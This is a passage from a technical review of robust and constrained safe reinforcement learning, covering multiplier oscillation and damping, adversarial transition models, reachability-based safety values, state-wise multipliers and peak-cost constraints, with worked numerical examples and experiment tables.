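Real programs take finite steps, which makes this worse. If x and λ both move by 0.1 times the rates above, each computed from the old values, every step multiplies the squared distance by 1.01, so a pair that starts at a distance of 0.5 reaches 1 after about 140 steps. The spiral stops growing only when λ reaches zero, its lower limit, and x and λ keep oscillating after that. Updating λ from the agent's new speed instead of the old one prevents the outward spiral, but the distance still doesn't shrink.

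### Curvature and damping

The circles arise because the reward is a straight line. At λ = 1 every speed is equally good for the agent, so nothing pulls it towards 6. Suppose instead that each extra unit of speed is worth less than the one before, with a reward of 7x − x²/2. The slope of this reward is 7 − x, so

x′ = 7 − x − λ = (1 − λ) − (x − 6).

The solution is still x = 6 and λ = 1, but the new term −(x − 6) always pushes the speed back towards 6. The squared distance now falls at the rate 2(x − 6)², and after one lap less than 3 percent of the original distance is left.

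Baelde works out the general case for a linear version of this loop. Let k be the curvature of the reward, which is 0 for the straight line and 1 in the example just given, and let the cost rise by one unit per unit of speed. With finite steps, the loop settles only if η_λ is smaller than k, so no step size works when k = 0. The loop still oscillates before settling if η_λ/η_π is larger than k²/4. To avoid this when k = 1, the multiplier's step size must be at most a quarter of the policy's. The code libraries use a ratio of about 100, at which the loop oscillates unless k is at least 20.

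The designer can't choose the curvature of the task, but can add a term with the same effect. One option is to replace the agent's penalty weight λ with λ + k(x − 6), which responds immediately to the current violation as well as to the accumulated one. The dynamics x′ = 1 − λ then become x′ = 1 − λ − k(x − 6), the same equation as for the curved reward. The extra term is zero at the solution, so it doesn't move the solution. In control engineering, λ is the integral part of a controller, because it is the running sum of past violations, and the new term is the proportional part. These are the "I" and "P" of "PID" in the title of the 2020 paper, and the "D" is a derivative part, which responds to how fast the violation changes. Bossens and Nitanda get a similar effect with an augmented Lagrangian, in which the policy's penalty weight is λ + η_λ(J_c − b).

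*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) damps the multiplier instead, by adding a penalty on the square of λ. With this penalty, the method provably converges in its last iterate, the policy that training ends with, and not just on average. However, the penalty also biases the result. If it is (ω/2)λ² in the speed example, the multiplier follows λ′ = x − 6 − ωλ, and training settles at λ = 1 and x = 6 + ω. With ω = 0.1, the agent drives at 6.1 and stays slightly over the budget of 6.

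The same problem appears with neural networks, though less neatly. Baelde trained a standard constrained agent in an environment where the policy's effect on the cost rose and fell periodically. When this variation was strong, λ fell into a sustained oscillation in 29 of 50 training runs with an ordinary multiplier. With a proportional term, this happened in 2 of 50 runs, but most of the loss in return remained.

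Baelde traces the oscillation to common software that updates the policy using a learned estimate of the cost but the multiplier using the measured cost. The learned estimate lags when the environment changes, and this mismatch contributes to the oscillation. Using the learned estimate for both suppressed the oscillation and halved the loss in return, but any error in the estimate then becomes a permanent error in the constraint. These experiments had no adversary. An adversary that keeps changing its policy could also make the critics lag, so the problem may well be worse in adversarial training, but nobody has shown that here.

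### From a sorted list to a learned adversary

Early algorithms for robust CMDPs computed the worst case, and later ones learned it. In *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020) considered problems with a finite list of states and estimated each transition probability from data. Their uncertainty set contains every next-state distribution whose L1 distance from the estimate (the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is at most a radius ψ. The radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the data contain that state and action, so the agent has to prepare for a wider range of transitions when there is less data.

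The robust constrained policy gradient algorithm has no adversary network. In each step of a training episode, it looks up the worst distribution in the set and draws the next state from it. After the episode, it updates the policy using the combined cost, then updates the Lagrange multiplier λ on a slower schedule.

To find the worst distribution, the algorithm only needs to sort the next states by value. Suppose an action leads to next states with values 10, 6 and 0, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for an average of 6.8. With a radius of 0.4, the algorithm can move at most 0.2 of probability, because any probability moved from one state to another counts twice in the L1 distance. It moves 0.2 from the state with value 10 to the state with value 0, which changes the probabilities to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 and lowers the average to 4.8. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler ball, the L1 set can also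 give probability to a next state that has zero probability under the estimate.

The list can contain either reward values or cost values, and the two usually lead to different worst distributions. Russel and colleagues note that one episode can follow only one of these distributions, and they let the designer choose which kind of robustness matters more. Their text minimizes the combined cost, but the policy update in their printed pseudocode increases it, so the pseudocode needs to be checked before use.

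Their only experiment, on inventory management, reports returns but no constraint costs. The robust constrained agent earned a higher average return than a robust agent without a constraint. A constraint can't raise the best achievable worst-case return, so this result probably reflects how well each agent learned, or the difference between the test and the worst case. A follow-up, *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2021), kept the objective and reshaped the reward so that the policy converges to a stable solution, but its practical benefit remained unproven.

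Bossens (2023), in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, identified three weaknesses of the sorted list. It guards against the worst case for the reward or the cost, but not for the combination that the agent optimizes. It exposes an untrained agent to the worst case from the first episode. It can also change abruptly. If the critic wrongly rates one state as the worst, that state becomes too likely as the next state after every action, until the critic's error is corrected and all the distributions jump again.

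Bossens's first remedy keeps the list but sorts the next states by V_r − λV_c. This protects the whole Lagrangian and solves only the problem of the wrong target. The second, *Adversarial RCPG*, replaces the list with a neural network ν(s′ | s, a) that outputs the probabilities of the next states. The network starts as a copy of the estimated dynamics and becomes harder gradually, as training goes on. Its gradient is

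V(s′) · ∇ log ν(s′ | s, a), with V = V_r − λV_c,

summed over the steps of the episode. The adversary moves against this gradient, so next states with a low combined value become more likely. Bossens proves that this step does lower the agent's Lagrangian, and that the mirrored step for the policy raises it.

The adversary also has to stay inside the uncertainty set, and a second multiplier, λ_adv, penalizes it for exceeding the radius. If the program measured the deviation only in the states that occur in the episodes, the adversary could steer the agent into states where its deviation is small and distort the dynamics freely elsewhere. Bossens therefore computes this part of the gradient from randomly drawn states and actions.

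### The 2023 experiments

In each experiment, a random policy first gathered data to estimate the dynamics and the uncertainty set. Each algorithm then trained for 5,000 episodes, with step sizes of 0.001 for the policy and the adversary and 0.0001 for both multipliers, all decreasing over time. Finally, the trained agent ran, with no further learning, in altered versions of the environment. The experiments used 20 training runs per algorithm and 50 test episodes per setting.

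In the inventory task, the agent buys and sells goods for 100 steps and should rarely buy more than a set limit. The tests changed the mean and spread of customer demand in nine combinations. In the two navigation tasks, the agent crosses a five-by-five grid in which some squares incur a cost. Test A changed the probability that a move succeeds. In test B, some moves in the first grid took the agent to a wrong square, while half of all moves in the second grid failed and took it in the most harmful direction.

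The score is the return minus 500 times the amount by which the cost exceeds the budget, so the penalty for even a small violation outweighs the return.

| Test | Learned adversary | Sorted list, reward and cost | Sorted list, reward only | Sorted list, cost only | Constraint, not robust | No constraint, not robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | −3059 | 32 | −3843 | −7812 | −3977 | −28092 |
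| Navigation 1A | −77 | −191 | −4826 | −200 | −134 | −9444 |
| Navigation 1B | −72 | −274 | −4751 | −735 | −124 | −8686 |
| Navigation 2A | −48 | −317 | −276 | −31 | −259 | −512 |
| Navigation 2B | −1437 | −1451 | −1825 | −1259 | −1682 | −2396 |

Training with the learned adversary produced the best or second-best agent in every test, but that agent isn't necessarily safe. Its score in the inventory task corresponds to about six units of cost above the budget, and only the agent with the sorted list for the whole Lagrangian had a positive score there. Bossens suggests that sudden changes in the dynamics do little harm in this task because the stock can go from any level to any other.

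In the first grid, the ordinary constrained agent, which trained without any worst case, beat all three agents with a sorted list, none of which found the way to the goal. The two whose lists included the cost mostly stayed within budget, but the reward-only agent exceeded it by more than nine units of cost on average. The cost-only agent scored exactly −200 in test 1A, with no variation between runs, which is the score for wandering safely until the 200 steps are over. This fits Bossens's second objection, that starting with the worst case can prevent the agent from learning the task at all. The learned adversary's training curves were also much smoother.

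The cost-only list did better in the second grid. Bossens attributes this to the smaller uncertainty set and shorter episodes, which make the worst case less severe at the start, and to a constraint that is harder to meet than the goal is to find. The estimation phase had 10,000 episodes instead of 100, and every move succeeded, so the radius was at most 0.085, compared with up to 0.7 in the first grid. In Test 2B half of the moves failed, an L1 distance of about 1 from the estimated dynamics. No training adversary within that radius could have produced a disturbance that large, and every agent went well over budget. With a weight of 500, even the best score, −1259, means an average excess of more than 2, several times the budget of 0.4.

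These problems are small enough for the adversary to output a probability for every possible next state, which would not be possible for a walking robot.

### Guarantees and larger tests

Bossens and Nitanda removed this restriction by letting the adversary adjust a few parameters of a continuous transition distribution, within fixed limits. Their policy update is a form of mirror descent, which improves the Lagrangian but penalizes the policy for moving away from its previous version. They also prove how fast the method converges when there are finitely many states. If the algorithm has to estimate all values from samples, the error falls in proportion to T^(−1/3), where T is the number of samples, so halving the error takes eight times as many. The proof assumes a rectangular uncertainty set of limited size and exact gradients for the adversary. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust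 Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) also bounds the number of updates that a robust constrained method needs.

The sample-based result guarantees the cost only on average over all policies of the training run, each measured against the adversary it faced at the time. The circling driver would satisfy such a guarantee, since its average speed is 6. If a designer deploys only the last policy, the result does not guarantee that policy's cost.

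The experiments compare versions with and without an adversary, and with an ordinary or an augmented multiplier. The table shows the average penalized score after the longest training, with the score in the worst tested environment in brackets. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Ordinary λ, no adversary | Ordinary λ, adversary | Augmented λ, no adversary | Augmented λ, adversary |
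|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole, limit on cart speed | 36 (−18) | 37 (12) | 35 (−28) | 37 (13) |
| Inventory, one product | −838 (−939) | −933 (−1118) | −838 (−939) | −838 (−940) |
| Inventory, three products | −1139 (−5469) | −2198 (−5526) | −1146 (−4664) | −928 (−3118) |

The adversary helped in the pole task, where it barely changed the average and raised the worst case from below zero to above zero. It brought no gain in the one-product inventory task, and in the three-product task it helped only with the augmented multiplier. With an ordinary multiplier, it made the agent worse in both inventory tasks. The speed example suggests that damping may matter more when the agent also faces an adversary, but three tasks are too few to establish this.

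Longer training didn't always make the agents more robust. In the pole task, the worst score of the agent with an adversary and an ordinary multiplier fell from 25 after 20,000 steps to 12 after 200,000, while its average return rose from 35 to 40. The agent without an adversary changed in the same direction. Both probably learned to use more of their budget, which left less margin when the dynamics changed.

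All of these tests varied the dynamics only between their nominal values and the edge of the uncertainty set, so the agents never faced a disturbance that their adversary was not allowed to use.

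## Can safety be held at every moment instead of on average?

A budget on the expected cost permits some disasters however well the agent and the adversary train. In Tetteh and Fleming's example, the harm was concentrated in a few bad episodes, but it can also be concentrated in a few starting states. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Feasible Actor-Critic* that, because J_c averages over all starting states, a policy may be unsafe from one particular start every time. Suppose a warehouse robot starts from one of 100 docks at random, and from one of them it always hits a shelf. If a collision costs 1, then J_c is 0.01 and the policy meets a budget of 0.05. J_c doesn't show which dock is dangerous. Adding up costs over time has a similar effect within an episode, because a hundred scrapes of cost 0.1 have the same total as one crash of cost 10.

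The alternative is to judge a path by its worst moment.

### The safety value and the robust invariant set

The safety value of a state s is the smallest safety margin h that occurs from s onward when the agent follows π and the adversary follows ν:

V_h(s; π, ν) = min over t ≥ 0 of h(s_t), with s₀ = s.

If it is negative, the path contains a violation, and no number of comfortable steps can make up for it. The agent tries to raise this number and the adversary tries to lower it, which gives a new zero-sum game:

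V_h*(s) = max over π, min over ν, of V_h(s; π, ν).

The game comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, a branch of control theory that computes which states a system can reach or avoid. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances*, use the game to define the maximal robust invariant set, which contains every state with V_h*(s) ≥ 0. For each state in this set, some policy keeps the agent safe under every allowed disturbance. If the agent is in a state outside the set, an adversary can force a violation whatever the agent does, even if that state violates no constraint.

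Suppose a car is 0.8 m from a wall and its brakes slow it by 4 m/s². The margin h is the distance to the wall, made negative if the car can't stop within that distance. Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2·4) metres, so the top safe speed is √(2·4·0.8) = 2.53 m/s. If an adversary can push the car from behind and cancel up to 1 m/s² of braking, the worst case is a full push all the way to the wall. That leaves 3 m/s² of braking and lowers the top safe speed to √(2·3·0.8) = 2.19 m/s.

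| Speed at 0.8 m | Safety value without a push | Safety value with the worst push |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.13 m |
| 2.4 m/s | 0.08 m | −0.16 m |
| 2.6 m/s | −0.05 m | −0.33 m |

At 2.4 m/s the car has not touched anything, and on an undisturbed road it can still stop with 8 cm to spare. But the adversary can make it hit the wall at about 1 m/s, even if it brakes fully from this moment. The agent's mistake was reaching this point at this speed, so a rule against hitting the wall has to become a rule that the gap is at least v²/6, which constrains speed and distance together.

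The robust invariant set depends on the adversary's strength. A push of 5 m/s² would overpower the brakes and move even a parked car into the wall, so no state would be safe. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) derives, for linear systems, disturbance sizes large enough to rule out any robust invariant set.

### A recursive equation, and what the discount does to it

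A learning program cannot follow endless paths, but it can compare neighbouring states. The optimal safety value satisfies

V_h*(s) = min{ h(s), max over a, min over d, of V_h*(s′) },

where s′ is the state that follows from s, the agent's action a and the disturbance d. The value of a state is the margin now or the best value the agent can secure for the next state, whichever is smaller. The adversary moves second, so its push can depend on the action that the agent has just chosen.

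This equation has too many solutions to learn from. Take a parked car with a margin of 1 that stays where it is, without any disturbance. Its next state is the same state, so the equation reads V = min{1, V}, and every number up to 1 satisfies it. A learner that starts with a guess of −5 would keep it forever. Li and colleagues therefore use a discounted version, which goes back to earlier work on reachability without a reward:

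V(s) = (1 − γ_h) h(s) + γ_h min{ h(s), max over a, min over d, of V(s′) }.

The discount factor γ_h lies between 0 and 1. For the parked car the only solution is now V = 1, and in general each application of the equation multiplies the largest error by at most γ_h. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ_h as the probability that the episode continues. Otherwise the episode ends at once, and only the current margin counts. As γ_h approaches 1, the solution approaches the true safety value.

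For any smaller γ_h, discounting can make an unsafe state look safe. Suppose the margin is 1 now and will be −0.1 from the next step on, whatever the agent does. The true safety value is −0.1. With γ_h = 0.9, the discounted value is 0.1·1 + 0.9·(−0.1) = 0.01, so the state counts as safe one step before a certain violation. With γ_h = 0.99, it is −0.089, which has the correct sign. The discounted equation mixes in the current margin, which is never lower than the true safety value, so the computed safe set can be too large but not too small.

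El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, object that earlier work achieved either an equation that could be learned or a value with the correct meaning, but not both. They discount the margin and take the smallest γᵗh(s_t) along the path. Since γᵗ is positive, discounting does not change the margin's sign, and the value in the example is 0.9·(−0.1) = −0.09. They prove that the matching recursive equation has a single solution, and their numerical results agree closely with exact methods. However, their system has no adversary. Over an endless horizon, γᵗ also shrinks towards zero, so every state that stays safe forever has the value 0, and a learned approximation has to distinguish 0 from slightly negative numbers.

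### Computing the set and then using it

Li and colleagues compute the robust invariant set by policy iteration. In each round, they solve the discounted equation for the current policy's safety value under the worst disturbance in every state, then change the policy in each state to the action with the highest worst-case value. They prove that the safety value never falls in any state from one round to the next and that it converges to the solution of the discounted equation. The set of states that the current policy can keep safe therefore never shrinks, and it ends up as the maximal set.

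The proof assumes finite sets of states, actions and disturbances, and deterministic dynamics. It also assumes that every evaluation step is solved exactly and that γ_h is close enough to 1. With finitely many states, some γ_h below 1 gives exactly the right set, because every unsafe state's value turns negative as γ_h approaches 1. When speed and distance vary continuously, some unsafe states have values arbitrarily close to zero, and a thin strip of them usually passes as safe.

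For continuous problems, Li and colleagues replace the exact steps with three neural networks. A critic Q_h(s, a, d) estimates the safety value after a given action and disturbance, the safety policy learns actions that raise it, and the adversary learns disturbances that lower it.

They tested this on a mass that moves along a line, where the true set has a formula. The position and speed must both stay between −2 and 2. The agent can accelerate the mass by up to 1, and the adversary by up to 0.5. Stopping from speed 1 takes a distance of 0.5 without the adversary and 1 with it. The learned boundaries matched the true ones well in both cases, but the problem has only two state variables.

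The safest policy is to stop the car immediately, which is of little use for a task. To earn reward, the agent can take any action with Q_h(s, a, ν(s)) ≥ 0. A car 0.8 m from the wall may therefore drive at whichever speed up to 2.19 m/s earns the most reward. Li and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier to train a separate task policy that maximizes reward under this constraint, while the critic and the adversary are still learning.

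The loss uses a single multiplier λ for the average of Q_h over the states in the training data. The multiplier rises only when this average is negative, so large margins on an open road can offset negative ones near a wall. The safety value was supposed to remove averaging, but the single multiplier reintroduces it in the last step.

Li and colleagues tested their method on two tasks. In one, a cart had to reach a target quickly while keeping its pole within 0.2 radians of upright. In the other, a simulated two-dimensional drone had to fly in a circle at a height between 0.5 and 1.5. The adversary could apply the same kind of force as the agent, at half the strength. They compared their method with a constrained agent that had an average cost budget, and with an agent that learned a safety value under the assumption of no disturbance. Against the learned adversary, both of these agents violated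 the constraint substantially, while the new method had zero violations across five training runs per task. Without any disturbance, the new method also had zero violations, and its return was comparable to theirs.

The second comparison agent is more informative because its safety value assumed an undisturbed world, as in the example of the car that arrives at 2.4 m/s. One weakness of the test is that all the agents faced the adversary trained alongside the new method's agent. Li and colleagues did not train a new adversary against each finished policy. They also report considerable violations during training, so the agent has to learn in a simulator, but they consider the finished policy ready for the real system.

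### What a learned safety value does not guarantee

Once networks approximate the safety value, the convergence proof no longer applies, and several errors can make unsafe states look safe. The discount makes values too high, as shown above. A weak adversary does too, because the true worst case is at least as bad as the one it finds. The critic's own error can go either way, but near the boundary even a small overestimate can cause a crash. If the critic overestimates the value of the braking car by 5 cm, a speed of 2.26 m/s counts as safe, and under the worst push the car hits the wall at 0.55 m/s. A weak safety policy, by contrast, makes the safe set look smaller than it is.

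Seo and Bajcsy note that training in such games can also oscillate instead of settling, as the two policies adapt to each other. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* adds that the methods need many samples and are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned about states that no longer appear in its training data. These problems make it hard to guarantee safety after any limited amount of training. The survey also notes that the value function alone does not guarantee that an agent that has left the safe set will return to it.

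*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out that even an exact safety value guarantees safety only if disturbances stay within the bounded set and the modelling assumptions hold. A learned safety value can still serve as the switch in a safety filter, but how well this has worked on physical robots is a separate question.

### A separate multiplier for every state

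Giving each state its own price, λ(s), solves the problem of the averaged constraint. A continuous problem has infinitely many states, so a neural network takes the state as input and outputs the price. Ma and colleagues introduced such a network for a budget on the cost expected from each starting state, V_c(s) ≤ b. The agent minimizes, and the multiplier network maximizes, the average over starting states of

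−V_r(s) + λ(s) (V_c(s) − b).

The same construction works for a safety value, with −V_h(s) in place of V_c(s) − b. The limit of λ(s) depends on the state. For the car 0.8 m from the wall, the limit is zero at 1 m/s, where the constraint does not restrict the agent. At 2.19 m/s, going faster would earn more reward but leave the car unable to stop in time, so the limit is positive and finite.

No action is safe at 2.4 m/s, so there is a violation at every update and λ(s) grows without limit. The reward then has almost no weight in the loss for this state, and the agent learns to minimise the violation by braking fully. This is sensible when a violation is unavoidable. A single multiplier could produce this behaviour only by also increasing the penalty in every other state, which would make the agent overcautious on an open road.

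The multiplier λ(s) should be infinite in an infeasible state, but a computer cannot store an infinite value, so Ma and colleagues treat any λ(s) above a chosen threshold as a sign that the state is infeasible. The driving planner in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) uses the same rule, and in their work on dual robustness, Li and colleagues cap the network's output. The threshold has to suit the scale of the reward. If a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the finite multipliers also rise tenfold, and λ(s) at an ordinary boundary state may then exceed the threshold.

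Ma and colleagues also claim that their agent's optimal reward is at least as high as under the average constraint. This looks doubtful, because they show that when all starting states are feasible, any policy that meets the limit from every start also meets it on average. The stricter constraint therefore leaves fewer policies to choose from, and both statements can be true only if it does not lower the optimal reward.

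In practice, multiplier networks oscillate even more than a single multiplier. Zhang, Yang and colleagues give two reasons in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A network generalizes, so raising the penalty inside an obstacle also raises the penalty in the safe area next to it. And once the policy avoids an obstacle, the training data contain fewer states from that area, so the network can lose a penalty that is still needed.

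Their remedy has two parts. The first is the augmented Lagrangian that Bossens and Nitanda used with a single multiplier, now applied to each state. The second changes how the network learns. Ordinary gradient steps on its parameters move the prices of many states at once, in proportions that nobody chose. Zhang and colleagues instead calculate the price that each sampled state should have,

target(s) = max{ 0, λ(s) + ρF(s) },

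where F(s) is the estimated violation from that state and ρ is a penalty factor. They then fit the network to these targets in several small steps. The network updates only once for every 200 policy updates, and its learning rate is a tenth of the policy's.

They prove that the multipliers converge and any policy that training converges to is optimal. The proof assumes that the networks can represent every function exactly, that each policy update finds the true minimum, and that the return is concave and the cost convex in the policy. Under these assumptions every local optimum is also a global one, which is rarely true for a neural network policy.

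The experiments cover eight simulated tasks, with five training runs each, in which agents avoid obstacles, stay within boundaries or keep to a speed limit. Averaged over the tasks, the new algorithm combined high return and low cost better than seven others. It oscillated more without the fitting step. Maps of λ(s) looked plausible. As an agent moved faster, λ(s) rose in the area around an obstacle, where the agent would need more room to brake. The older multiplier network assigned high values to almost the whole map at high speed.

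To avoid overcautious policies, Zhang and colleagues allowed these agents a discounted expected cost of up to 0.1 from each state instead of setting a strict limit at every step. With their discount factor of 0.99, a single certain violation 230 steps ahead adds 0.099 to this cost, which is within the limit. There was no adversary, so the results concern the stability of training, and robustness to disturbances remains untested.

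### When no price gives the right policy

The single-bowl assumption can fail in very small problems. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* replaces the total cost with the peak cost, the highest cost of any single step, and requires it to stay within b. This is equivalent to the every-step limit with h = b − c. The paper shows that strong duality can fail for such a constraint even when Slater's condition holds.

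In its example, the agent repeatedly chooses whether to stop or continue. Stopping earns 4, has no cost and ends the episode. Continuing earns 8, has a cost of 0.5 and leads back to the same choice. The discount factor is 0.9 and the budget on the peak cost is 0.4. Always continuing earns 8/(1 − 0.9) = 80, but its peak cost of 0.5 exceeds the budget. If the agent stops with probability p at every step, its estimated peak cost is (1 − p)/2, so p must be at least 0.2. The best permitted return is then 7.2/0.28, or about 25.7, but the Lagrangian problem has a value of 64.8. The printed proof gives the multiplier the wrong sign; correcting it changes neither value.

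The gap exists because the peak, unlike a total, counts only once. After the first "continue", stopping no longer lowers the peak, but an agent without memory keeps choosing at random at every step and soon stops anyway. An agent that chose once, at the start, to continue forever with probability 0.8 or stop with probability 0.2 would earn 0.8·80 + 0.2·4 = 64.8 with the same estimated peak cost. A multiplier cannot lead the memoryless agent to p = 0.2, because at the critical value of 152, always stopping and always continuing are equally good and every mixture is worse.

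The example also shows a weakness in the constraint. An agent with p = 0.2 satisfies the constraint but exceeds the budget in 80 percent of episodes, when it continues at the first step and incurs a cost of 0.5. The paper's recursive estimate of the peak averages over the agent's random choices and equals the true peak only in the deterministic case.

In place of a multiplier, the paper minimizes the larger of two numbers, each under the worst transition kernel in an uncertainty set:

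max{ −J_r/β, peak cost − b }.

Rewards lie between −1 and 0 here, so the first number is never negative. The agent lowers its peak cost while the violation is the larger of the two, and otherwise improves its return. If β is at least 1/((1 − γ)ε), the best policy for this objective has a worst-case return at least as high as the original problem allows and exceeds the budget by at most ε. In the first experiment β is 25, which at a typical discount factor of 0.99 would guarantee only that the policy exceeds the budget of 2 by at most 4.

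The method also makes the critics pessimistic by adding a term that grows with the weights in their last layer. The term is therefore larger when the estimated value changes steeply from state to state, which is when an error in the dynamics does more harm.

In the first experiment, a cart had to balance a pole while staying within 1 unit of the centre. Random noise was added to gravity, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in training and 2 in testing. The robust agent had a peak cost of zero. An agent with the same objective but no noise in training stayed under the budget of 2, and an ordinary multiplier agent went over it. That budget is loose because the cost outside the permitted zone equals the distance from the centre, so the cart can stray twice as far as it should.

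The second experiment limited the joint torques of the simulated half-cheetah. Under altered gravity, the robust agent stayed below its budget of 0.1 and had the highest return, but gravity varied less in this test than in training, with a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 2. Gravity varied at random in both experiments, so no adversary searched for the worst case. The paper also leaves open whether the algorithm converges.

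## Should the adversary raise cost or lower reward?

The disturbance that lowers the reward most may not be the one that raises the cost most, so training against a worst-case adversary requires defining "worst".

Suppose an agent has a cost budget of 10, and the adversary can choose between two disturbances, A and B. Under A, the agent's policy earns a reward of 4 at a cost of 5. Under B, it earns a reward of 9 at a cost of 12. For a delivery robot, A could be mud that slows it down. B could be a slope that makes it roll faster, so it arrives early but bumps into people on the way.

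A reward-minimizing adversary picks A, so the cost is 5 and the policy looks safe. A cost-maximizing adversary picks B and exposes the violation. More training would not lead the reward-minimizing adversary to B, because B raises the agent's reward.

A shared adversary, which minimizes J_r − λJ_c, compares 4 − 5λ for A with 9 − 12λ for B, so it picks B only if λ is above 5/7, or about 0.71. But λ responds to the measured cost, which depends on the adversary's choice. If λ starts at 0.5, the adversary picks A, the cost is under budget, and λ falls. A lower λ favors A even more, so λ falls to zero and training never finds the violation. If λ starts at 1, the adversary picks B, the cost is over budget, and λ rises. For the same policy, the starting value of λ determines whether training finds the violation.

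### One adversary for both aims

As the agent changes during training, a shared adversary can return to B, though late. Suppose the agent can scale its effort by a factor k, so that A gives reward 4k at cost 5k and B gives reward 9k at cost 12k. The highest effort that is safe under both disturbances is k = 10/12, or about 0.83, where B costs exactly 10. The matching multiplier is 0.75, because at that value the agent gains nothing by changing its effort under B (9 − 12 · 0.75 = 0). Since 0.75 is above 0.71, a shared adversary picks B, so all three learners can settle on the right answer.

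However, λ only has to drop by 0.04 for the adversary to switch to A, and in the speed example λ swung between 0 and 2. After the switch, the measured cost falls from 10 to 4.2, so λ keeps falling, and the agent increases its effort because cost is penalized less. λ rises again only when the cost under A passes 10, at k = 2, where the cost under B would be 24. If the agent's effort can't exceed 1.5, λ falls to zero and stays there. Training then ends with a policy that costs 7.5 under A, which is within budget, and 18 under B.

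A better search does not solve this problem, because at λ = 0.5 the worst disturbance for the shared objective is A, so even a perfect adversary picks it. Bossens and Nitanda prove that, for a fixed policy and a fixed λ, the gap between their adversary's disturbance and the worst one shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t update steps. Their augmented multiplier makes the switch to A slightly easier, because it weighs the cost by less than λ whenever the agent is under budget.

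The shared adversary needs only one network. For a given λ, it plays an ordinary zero-sum game against the agent, which is why convergence proofs exist for it. The exact solution of the min-max-max problem enforces the budget, but it is hard to reach by small steps. The conflict between the worst case for cost and the worst case for reward also weakens the duality argument behind the multiplier.

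A designer can reduce the risk by starting with a high λ. Bossens started λ at 50 in the inventory task, where the agent can stay within budget from the beginning, and at 1 in the grid tasks, where the agent first has to find a way to the goal. Either value would make the adversary begin with B in the example above, but the threshold depends on the units. If the designer measures reward in cents instead of dollars, the threshold rises from 0.71 to 71, and a starting value of 50 is too low.

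### An adversary with a single aim

A reward-minimizing adversary is a reasonable choice when low reward and high cost go together. A walking robot that falls stops earning reward and also damages itself, so a reward-minimizing adversary will try to make it fall. If B gave a reward of 3 instead of 9, both kinds of adversary would pick it.

When the kernel with the lowest return is not the one with the highest cost, a violation can be missed because of how the problem is formulated. Bossens defines the worst kernel in the robust CMDP as the one with the lowest return and requires the budget to hold under that kernel. In the example, that kernel is A, and the policy stays within budget under it. Bossens also mentions choosing the kernel with the highest cost instead, which would reveal the violation.

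For the constraint alone, a reward-minimizing adversary adds nothing to a perfect cost-maximizing one. A policy that stays within budget under the highest cost any allowed disturbance can cause also stays within budget under every other allowed disturbance, including those that lower the reward. But staying within budget under the reward-minimizing disturbance does not guarantee that the policy won't exceed the budget under another.

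Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested a cost-maximizing adversary on five simulated tasks with a cart and pole, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. In 5 percent of the training steps, the adversary replaced the agent's action with one meant to raise the cost. Each episode had 1,000 steps, a step cost 1 if the robot broke its safety rule, and the budget was 100. The tests had no adversary but changed the robots' bodies:

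| Robot | Property changed | Value in training | Range of test values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | length of the pole | 1 | 0.75 to 1.25 |
| Two-legged walker | length of the torso | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Four-legged robot | density of the torso | 1000 | 500 to 1500 |

Across all tasks and test values, 82 percent of the policies from adversarial training stayed within budget, compared with 51 percent from ordinary constrained training. They also averaged about half the cost and 5 percent more reward. Domain randomization reached 76 percent when it varied the same property as the tests, but only 55 percent when it varied a different one. Adversarial training did not require knowing in advance which property the tests would vary. However, Queeney and Benosman did not train a reward-minimizing adversary, so we cannot tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from the adversary's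 objective.

Queeney and Benosman's own method has no adversary, but it does treat raising cost and lowering reward separately. For each recorded step, it makes five altered versions of the next state by stretching or shrinking the change in each state variable by up to 20 percent. The reward critic ranks the five by return, the cost critic ranks them by cost, and each takes a weighted average, with weights of about 46, 23, 15, 10 and 6 percent from worst to best. Queeney and Benosman prove that this is equivalent to a problem with one worst case for the return and another for the cost. The method kept 80 percent of the policies within budget, and their average reward was 8 percent higher than with ordinary constrained training. The adversary did better on the two tasks with the four-legged robot, and the method without an adversary did better on the other three.

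A cost-maximizing adversary can leave the agent's reward unprotected. Suppose the original way of doing the task earns a reward of 4 under A and 9 under B, and a second way has the same costs but earns 6 under A and 8 under B. An agent that trains only against B prefers the original way, so its reward drops to 4 when it meets A. An agent that also prepares for A chooses the second way and earns at least 6 under either.

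### Two adversaries and one policy

Li and colleagues use both kinds of adversary in their dually robust actor-critic (DRAC) algorithm. The constraint h(s) ≥ 0 must hold at every step, so the cost-maximizing adversary lowers the safety value, which is the smallest margin h(s) that will occur from a state onward. Safety takes priority over reward. Inside the robust invariant set, where some policy can stay safe whatever the disturbance, the agent may use only actions that keep it there. Among these, it looks for the highest return against the reward-minimizing adversary. Outside the set, it ignores reward and takes the safest action. With this ordering, the agent in theory needs no multiplier to weigh reward against safety.

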